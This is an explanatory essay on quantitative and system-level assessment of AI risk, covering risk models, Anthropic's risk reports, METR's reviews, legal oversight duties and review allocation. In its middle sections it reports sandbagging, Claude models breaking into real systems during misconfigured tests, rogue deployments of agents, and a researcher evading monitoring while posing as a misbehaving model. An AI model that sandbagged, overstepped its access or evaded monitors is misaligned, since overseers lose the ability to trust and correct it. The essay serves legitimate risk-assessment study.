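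Insuring many customers doesn't remove the risk of a fault they all share. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that costs every customer $100,000, and each customer loses $1,000 in any other year. The expected annual loss is $1,990 per customer. If losses were independent, an insurer could add customers until the average loss was nearly certain to be close to $1,990. But because the update affects every customer, there is a 1% chance that the average will be $100,000, however many customers the insurer has. Xu and colleagues therefore want reinsurance, public support or limits on cover for such events.

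### Harms that are missing from the model

A risk model can add up only the scenarios someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

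Leaving out a single scenario can matter more than any error in the others. A catastrophe that happens once a century on average and costs $1 billion adds $10 million a year to expected damage, five times the total in the opening example. SaferAI acknowledges that it favoured scenarios with historical precedents, arguing that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is reasonable for the number of attacks but weaker for expected damage, which can depend mostly on a few extreme events. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates the total when such events dominate, and that analysts should model them separately.

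Analysts can also miss routes to harm within a scenario. The standard way to allow for this in a Bayesian network is a *leak term*, the chance that the event happens in a way the analysts didn't model. SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. In the opening example, a leak of one percentage point would raise the chance of success from 2% to about 3% and the expected damage to almost $3 million.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy modelled on terrorism insurance. A US programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One example is a bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, with the exact street corner and wind direction specified. For AI, one team would regularly write scenarios in similar detail, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. Each round would inform the next. The detail could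 also reduce exaggerated fears, since a vague catastrophe may seem less plausible once someone has to describe every step.

This should lengthen the list of scenarios, but the underwriters would have no past losses to learn from, so their probabilities could still be badly wrong. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that, under assumptions about its costs, the process gives better estimates than history alone. They have not yet compared the process's estimates with real events. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations skip the earlier step of systematically listing the ways people could misuse their systems.

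### Quantities that change together

SaferAI's models treat the chance of success and the number of attackers as independent, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. In the opening example, if all three quantities rise and fall together, the middle estimate stays at $2 million, but the average over all draws rises from about $2.6 million to $4.4 million. Dependence can also reduce the risk. If heavy losses led companies to improve their defences, more attempts would coincide with a lower chance of success.

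All nine models assume that benchmark scores show what an AI system can do. If testers didn't get a system's best performance, or if it deliberately underperformed (known as *sandbagging*), every scenario would start from too low a score, and all nine models' estimates could be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other quantity if they added it to the models.

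SaferAI also presented the method on the forum LessWrong, in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. A commenter named Fabien suggested asking experts directly for the total expected damage. He argued that experts can then account for how attackers and defenders react, which a fixed formula leaves out. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question into parts gave better estimates. It added that experts asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind.

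The team also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien objected that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. If a model uses only the parts, its designers' choice of formula hides this disagreement. He is right that agreement on the parts can't validate the formula. The breakdown is still useful because it shows which step contributes most to the estimated risk, and so where a safeguard might help most. SaferAI would like to ask experts to estimate both the parts and the total, then compare the results, but hasn't yet had the time or money. If experts' totals were ten times the model's, that would be a reason to look for a route to harm that the model had left out.

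Khlaaf raises a different objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Techniques such as *fault trees*, which trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures, come from hardware, where parts break at random and engineers know how often. Software fails because of its design, so failure rates for its parts can't show what is wrong with the whole. This is less of a problem for SaferAI's cyber models, whose probabilities mostly describe differences between attackers and victims, than for harm that an AI system causes by itself. SaferAI says in its methodology paper that the method should also apply to loss of control over AI, but in the LessWrong discussion the team said it was taking a more qualitative approach to that risk.

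### False precision and risk matrices

People may trust a dollar figure more than the evidence behind it deserves. SaferAI replies that explicit numbers let critics find the estimate they disagree with, which is hard to do with a bare claim that AI "significantly" increases a risk. It cites the first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, published in 1975. Critics attacked the study's estimates, and the US nuclear regulator partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the major failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events that same year. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that industries with mature risk management usually use risk models to weigh risks against costs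 and benefits. But nuclear engineers can test valves and pumps thousands of times, and nobody has comparable data on how criminals will use next year's AI.

Many organisations avoid such numbers by using a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against severity like Khlaaf's, with a rating in each cell. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and showed that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a grid counts a yearly probability below 10% as low and one between 10% and 50% as medium, and counts any damage between $1 million and $100 million as major:

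| | Yearly probability | Damage | Place in the grid | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 9% | $90 million | Low, major | $8.1 million |
| Risk B | 11% | $1.1 million | Medium, major | $121,000 |

The grid ranks B above A, although A's expected damage is 67 times as high. Cox found that grids can do worse than random choice when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a common pattern for AI systems.

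One risk can also be nearly 100 times as likely as another in the same cell, because "occasional" in Khlaaf's grid covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. A band that wide may fairly describe what analysts know, but they can't add two cells together or calculate how much a safeguard has reduced a risk that stays in the same cell. A range such as $0.6 million to $6.6 million expresses similar doubt and still allows both calculations.

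## Reports that judge overall risk

Khlaaf's grid gives a range of probabilities for the word "occasional", but Anthropic gives no range for words such as "very low" when it rates the most serious risks from its AI systems. Each rating comes from a *risk report*, a long document that describes how AI might cause a catastrophe, gathers very different kinds of evidence about it, and ends with an overall judgement.

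*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first report in this format, concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced 60 pages on nine routes to catastrophe. He adds that the models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them, so the low rating depended on the company's safeguards as well as on the models.

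### From evidence to a rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks. The report assesses Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that only employees use. Most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | Anthropic's main grounds | Rating |
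|---|---|---|
| AI models sabotage an organisation that relies on them | No sign of dangerous goals; monitoring and security controls | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Opus 4.6 is far from doing all of a researcher's work | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Filters, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft of the models | Very low but not negligible |
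| Better-resourced groups make new kinds of these weapons | Opus 4.6 is not yet capable enough to help them | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

On sabotage, Anthropic first argued that its experience with earlier models and its training methods gave it little reason to expect dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. Tests then found no consistent goals of that kind, though they did find some misbehaviour in particular situations. Anthropic judged that the model was too unreliable at complex tasks, and too poor at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, to have fooled the tests. Finally, it described its safeguards and examined eight ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as tampering with safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code.

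A risk report's main advantage over a test score is its breadth. A capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model without them, and an assessor can see this only by examining both the model and its safeguards.

Anthropic also distinguishes *marginal* risk, the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, from *absolute* risk, the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing one might prevent almost no harm, so each company could truthfully report a low marginal risk.

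### What "very low" means

Anthropic does give a number for severity, prioritising forms of sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose sabotage would raise that likelihood from 2% to 3%. If "very low" means a 1% chance of sabotage, the threat adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall likelihood of catastrophe. If it means a 1 in 10,000 chance, the threat adds only 1 in a million. The difference matters when deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

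Anthropic's wording also varies within the February report. The summary table rates the risk from automated research as "very low", but the section on that threat calls it "low for the time being", and the summary describes all four risks as "low". "Low" is sometimes a separate grade and sometimes a description that includes "very low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the next report, describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", so anyone comparing the post with February's table would think the rating had risen.

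A risk can also grow a lot without changing its grade. In April, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaced the sabotage category with "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

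The argument is structured like a risk model. Anthropic divides misalignment into forms it knows about, unknown forms that would appear in many situations, and unknown forms that would appear only in a few. The risk from each is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. But Anthropic mostly describes these quantities in words instead of giving numbers. It considers severe, widespread misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely", and thinks catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If those phrases mean 1% and 60%, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 52%, it is 2.4%, six times as high.

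Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they couldn't plan and act against the company without leaving signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, as the AI blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A shared assumption like this can matter more than the number of arguments. Three independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have only a 0.1% chance of all being wrong. But if all three depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%.

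According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its claims about naturally arising misalignment still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He agrees with the rating, though he doesn't accept every argument for it. He also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and that the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its sources.

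The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. An outside partner had set the tests up wrongly, and Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have been online, and found three such incidents. Part of the August argument is that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. thezvi objects that Anthropic missed these break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The break-ins happened during tests, so they don't refute an argument about employees' everyday use of the models, but they show that the company can fail to notice serious misconduct.

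In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into someone else's systems. Anthropic did not know this when it rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 that February.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first pass selected. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

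The two ratings cover slightly different things. According to thezvi, February's definition of sabotage included "more innocent mistakes" with high stakes, but the August category leaves out honest mistakes. The rating rose even though the definition became narrower in this respect. He also finds it odd that the report doesn't list cyberattacks among the main threats, given the year's events. The "low" rating doesn't cover everything Anthropic's models might do.

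### A survey of 16 employees

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, examined the February report's case on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's tests of the ability to automate research had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that its assessments of this ability were "more subjective than we would like".

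The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people would have had to give that same answer whether they put the chance at 40% or 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

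Five of the 16 participants didn't choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But following up only on the more worrying answers can make the result look safer. In its original review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

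The survey's wording was another problem. Employees read at the start that their answers would be a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a label above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its earlier experiment with software developers, that people accurately judge how AI affects their work. It wanted a larger sample, which would reduce the effect of individual misjudgements but wouldn't correct for a misconception common in the company.

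METR also found gaps in the reasoning. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for example if it did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the months the model had been in public use without credible reports that it had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. And if Anthropic used the same survey for a more capable model, it could get the same reassuring answers when they were no longer true.

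### Four companies at once

METR took another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited chain of thought, along with private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what information could be published, and then wrote a joint report.

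The question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence under three headings:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

Considering means, motive and opportunity together lets a report combine evidence that has no common unit. A test of programming skill bears on means, an example of deception on motive, and a weakness in monitoring on opportunity. An agent needs all three to cause harm deliberately, so strong evidence that one is missing can outweigh worrying evidence about the other two.

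METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them. This conclusion is more informative than a single grade because it separates a small incident from one that the company couldn't easily end, though it doesn't give a probability.

METR acknowledges the report's weaknesses. Any company could have left the exercise without explanation before approving the release of its information, so readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing its results. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

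METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected some of its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to the main conclusion. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a regulator can't easily use the report to find the one with the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the published summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

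### Who controls the review

METR's third assessment was of the August report's misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, call their work "relatively lightweight". thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the result as doubts about the method but agreement that the risk is low. The terms of the three assessments differed:

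| METR's assessment | What METR could see | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report, a private supplement and Anthropic's answers to questions | Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication |
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models and private information | Each company could withhold its own information or leave silently, but had no right to approve the report |
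| Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication |

Anthropic redacted nothing from either review and published no veto, but unused powers can still influence a reviewer who knows about them. That risk was lower in the first review because METR was free to say publicly that it was doing the work, so outsiders could have noticed if no review appeared. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

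Anthropic's policy seldom requires an outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the version in force in February required one only if a model passed a very high capability threshold and the company had significantly redacted the report. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers. thezvi notes that the Trust didn't request one for the August report. That report does include a review by Claude, which usefully raises the concern that training may have taught models to do well on the assessments. But a Claude model can't be an independent reviewer of the risk from Claude models.

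### When a finding about one part misleads

Several of these cases fit what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which means judging the whole from a part. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, partly because it had filters to block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had not covered one set of contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic raised its February risk rating after it discovered the gap. Even an entirely accurate test of how well the filters worked would not have shown where they were switched off.

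Judging a system by one part can also make it look more dangerous than it is. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and got past the monitoring software with modest effort. Taken alone, this result makes the monitoring look weaker than it is, because nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and planning, whereas a model usually writes its plans down where a monitor can read them. METR thinks monitors that covered the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This would be less reassuring if models began to reveal less of their reasoning, as OpenAI has acknowledged GPT-6 Astra does.

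Readers can also mistake a review of one section for a review of the whole report. METR agreed with Anthropic about automated research, but it didn't review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and one of the ratings in those sections later proved too favourable. Writing "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have misled readers about the report as a whole, even though it would have been accurate for the section METR read.

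### Claims that events can contradict

A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a risk rating of "very low" was right. But a risk report also contains smaller claims that people can check much sooner, such as which conversations a filter covers or how many employees gave a particular answer. Both of those claims in Anthropic's February report were found to be wrong within six months.

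Anthropic has a commercial interest in the risk rating. It concluded in February that continuing to develop and release its models was worth the risk, and a high rating would have made that conclusion harder to defend. But it disclosed the gap in its filters and the break-ins itself. thezvi, who was sceptical of the reports at first, now values them because they reveal problems the company didn't have to make public. This is a benefit, though outsiders can't tell what a company has left out.

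Anthropic could make its ratings easier to check by giving a probability range for each word it uses to rate risk and stating in advance what discoveries would change a rating. When it changes a definition, it could also rate the previous period again under the new one, so that readers could compare the two periods. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the months after March 2026. It tentatively plans to repeat its assessment late in the year, which would let it check that prediction.

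## Using system-level risk in governance decisions

Regulators and companies can't check everything, so they must decide how much effort to put into checking individual decisions and how much into checking the system that produces them. Lawyers argued about this long before AI, over welfare and disability claims in the United States.

### Cases or systems

In 1970, the US Supreme Court ruled that states had to offer people a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. The premise was that officials would make fewer mistakes if claimants had the kind of rights people have in court. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) explains that the law professor Jerry Mashaw thought this would fail because hearings suit claimants who are assertive, know the rules and can present evidence, and few people claiming benefits fitted that description. In a 1965 study the paper cites,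 only two of several hundred people refused aid knew enough about hearings to use one.

Mashaw wanted agencies to look for their own errors instead of waiting for claimants to complain. An agency would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, continually audit its decisions, and respond to recurring errors with training or extra staff. He called this "positive caseload management" in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), a report for ACUS, a US body that advises agencies on procedure.

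The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made a similar argument about social media platforms, which moderate enormous numbers of posts. Douek (2021) argued in *Governing Online Speech* that enforcing rules at this scale is a matter of probability and always involves error, so a platform has to balance interests across the whole system. Douek (2022) went further in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* and called relying on post-by-post review "accountability theatre", because the most important choices come earlier, when a platform designs its rules and filters. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 20,000 posts and 5% of the people affected appeal. If moderators decide every appeal correctly, they restore 1,000 posts. A filter that made 10% fewer of these errors would spare 2,000 posts, including some by people who would never have appealed.

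Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that individual decisions are part of the system, so nobody can understand the system without them. On the platforms she had studied, users flagged posts, people reviewed them, and their decisions regularly led to improvements in the automated filter. Complaints can also reveal faults that nobody is counting, since a failure rate covers only the failures someone has defined.

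Another argument for individual review is that if an official has to give someone the reasons for a decision, that person may notice that the rule is wrong. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) points out that automated systems combine deciding a case with making a rule, which the law used to keep separate. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code changes it for everyone.

People may also value a hearing for reasons other than accuracy. Someone about to lose their income may want to be heard even if the hearing barely lowers the error rate. In 1976, the Supreme Court adopted a test for how much procedure a person is due, which weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the government's costs. Mashaw criticised this test in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* for emphasising technique over the values that fair procedure is meant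 to serve.

Klonick accepts much of the case for assessing whole systems, including that appeals often come too late, offer too little and are a poor way to signal what needs to change. But she thinks audits and yearly reports can be done for show too, and cites research in which factory workers who were watched more closely got better at hiding what they did. She also fears giving a government agency the power to enforce an undefined standard of "quality" on people's speech. The last objection is strong for speech but weaker for a system that reads scans, where people mostly agree on what counts as an error.

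### The veterans' appeals board

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, most of them about disability, tried a version of what Mashaw had in mind. Its staff attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions and wrote to the judge whenever they found a legal error. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. They found that veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions at indistinguishable rates, and the courts sent both kinds back equally often.

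Meanwhile, the board was telling Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, the reviewers counted errors very leniently. When veterans further appealed decisions that the reviewers had marked error-free, nearly three quarters were sent back.

The three-quarters figure covers only appealed decisions, which are probably worse than average. If veterans had appealed one decision in ten, three-quarters of those would be 7.5% of all decisions, which is consistent with an accuracy rate of 92.5%. The random comparison is better evidence. If reviewers had been correcting the errors that courts cared about, the courts would have sent back fewer of the decisions those reviewers had checked. The comparison can't rule out that the prospect of review made judges more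 careful in every case, but that wouldn't explain why the corrections themselves made no difference.

This result favours neither approach, because reviewing individual drafts didn't improve them and the system-wide accuracy figure misled the people who relied on it. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020) that agencies need a mixture of outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management. (Ames had run the board's review office.) Ho and Marcus add in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that agencies should disclose enough for outsiders to verify such programmes. In practice, that means publishing how reviewers define an error as well as how many they find.

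### What the law requires

European law already imposes duties at both levels, though some of them don't apply yet.

| Law | Duty concerning the whole system | Duty to the individual | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep overall residual risk acceptable (Article 9) | Explain certain decisions on request (Article 86) | Article 9 postponed |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess systemic risks every year (very large platforms and search engines only) | Give reasons for each removal or restriction | In force |
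| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | None of this kind | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | None of this kind | In force |

The European Commission's *Article 9* covers AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit. It requires the developer to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". A developer could find each hazard acceptable on its own but not the overall risk. For example, if a system has 50 independent hazards, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is almost 5%.

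The article requires developers to first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. It sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, just as New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation that requires a company to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the harm it prevents. Two companies could both meet that standard and still leave very different levels of risk, because safeguards may cost more for one product than for another.

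Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It doesn't entitle them to a different decision, but the explanation could help them challenge the outcome under other laws.

Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It's less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86, which is outside the postponed part of the act but applies only to systems that count as high-risk.

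In their dispute, Douek used the Digital Services Act as an example of regulation that focuses too much on individual posts, while Klonick pointed to its provisions on automated moderation and systemic risk. A platform that must give every user a reason for a removal also produces a record of millions of reasons, which researchers can count to learn about the system as a whole.

For the most capable general-purpose models, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code asks them to define levels of risk in advance, explain which levels they consider acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria, which the company itself proposes. California leaves companies similar freedom, but can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. This makes companies harder to fine if their promises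 are vague.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

A *risk threshold* is a level of estimated risk above which a stated action must follow. In the standards that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any risks. If it set them afterwards, it could choose criteria that make the estimated risk acceptable.

The best-known threshold comes from aviation. For large passenger aircraft, any failure that could cause a catastrophe must have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed,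 somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, so the limit of one in a billion applies to each kind of failure and not to the whole aircraft.

Engineers check a design against this limit by calculating the probability of failure from parts whose failure rates they can measure. Verifying it by flying would take 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. If an aircraft has two power supplies and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, provided the failures are independent. If one failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other supply, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. Regulators don't accept a calculated failure rate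 for software and instead require a strict development process, with more demanding checks where a fault would be more dangerous.

It would be hard to do the same for AI, because a language model has no parts with known failure rates that engineers could combine. A company can add a second model to check the first, but different models tend to make the same errors. If the first model fails once in 1,000 uses and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the pair would let through one failure per million uses if their errors were independent. If the checker misses 5% of the first model's failures because it makes the same errors, the pair lets through about one failure per 20,000 uses.

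Direct measurement also can't detect behaviour as rare as one in a billion messages. The rarest behaviour that OpenAI expects to measure by replaying real conversations is 5,000 times as common, and forecasts that extrapolate from near-failures can be wrong by a large factor even when they extrapolate to rates much closer to those measured.

A useful limit for AI would also have to specify how much harm is acceptable per year, or per person exposed, and derive the rate per use from that. A chatbot that handles a billion messages a day could meet a limit of one catastrophe per billion messages and still cause one a day on average.

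Numerical thresholds work better for milder and more frequent failures. Auditors can support a limit of one failure in 10,000 with 30,000 checks that find no failures, and regulators can compare a driverless car's injury crashes with those of human drivers. For catastrophes, developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. These thresholds are easier to test, but they don't measure the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

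### What developers say they will accept

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%.

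None of the frameworks defined acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. Some gave only a severity. OpenAI's framework counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Without a probability, a reader can't tell whether a company would accept a 1-in-10 chance of such an event or only a one-in-a-million chance. No framework set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

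Companies were more willing to set numerical thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

Companies that state no explicit limit on the probability of a catastrophe have a reasonable defence. If nobody can measure that probability, a company that wrote "one in a million" in its framework would gain points without making anyone safer. Stelling and colleagues answer that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company weakens it. Their example is about capability thresholds, which were specific in xAI's draft framework but missing from the final version, published in August 2025. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of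 hacking ability. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft had specific thresholds.

The scores need some caution because they measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and a company could score well by setting a clear limit at a dangerously high level. The overall score weights four areas equally, so the gap between Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33% means little. The reviewers work at SaferAI, which, as they disclose, helped G42 write the framework that came third.

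The review also predates Anthropic's current policy. It gave Anthropic 50%, one of the four highest scores, for its commitment to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the current policy, published in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards.

### Where to send 1,000 reviews

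Even a rough estimate of risk can help auditors decide which cases to read. For example, a company might have two systems and enough staff to review 1,000 decisions a year. System A handles small refunds and System B handles insurance claims.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 900,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cost of each failure | €50 | €10,000 |
| Expected failures | 900 | 100 |
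| Expected harm | €45,000 | €1 million |
| Expected harm per decision | €0.05 | €100 |
| Reviews, if allocated by volume | 989 | 11 |

B causes 22 times as much harm as A, but if reviews are allocated by volume, B's 11 reviews have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. This allocation looks fair because every decision has the same chance of a review.

If reviewers check decisions before they take effect, each review can prevent at most the expected harm of that decision. Assigning all 1,000 reviews to B would cover €100,000 of expected harm, while allocating them by volume would cover about €1,150.

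Now suppose that B's failure rate was overstated 100-fold and is really 0.01%. B's expected harm falls to €10,000, which is less than A's €45,000. If the company can afford to repair only one system, and the repairs would cost the same and work equally well, it should repair A. But reviewing one of B's cases still covers €1 of expected harm, compared with €0.05 for one of A's. The original estimate of B's failure rate would have to be 2,000 times too high for reviewing A's cases to be equally worthwhile. An estimate that is too inaccurate for choosing which system to repair can therefore still be accurate enough for choosing which cases to review.

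The best allocation is different if the aim is to estimate total harm. A standard formula, *Neyman allocation*, gives each system reviews in proportion to $N\sigma$, where $N$ is the number of decisions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the harm per decision. With the original figures, B gets about 875 reviews and A gets 125. With B's corrected rate, B still gets about 410.

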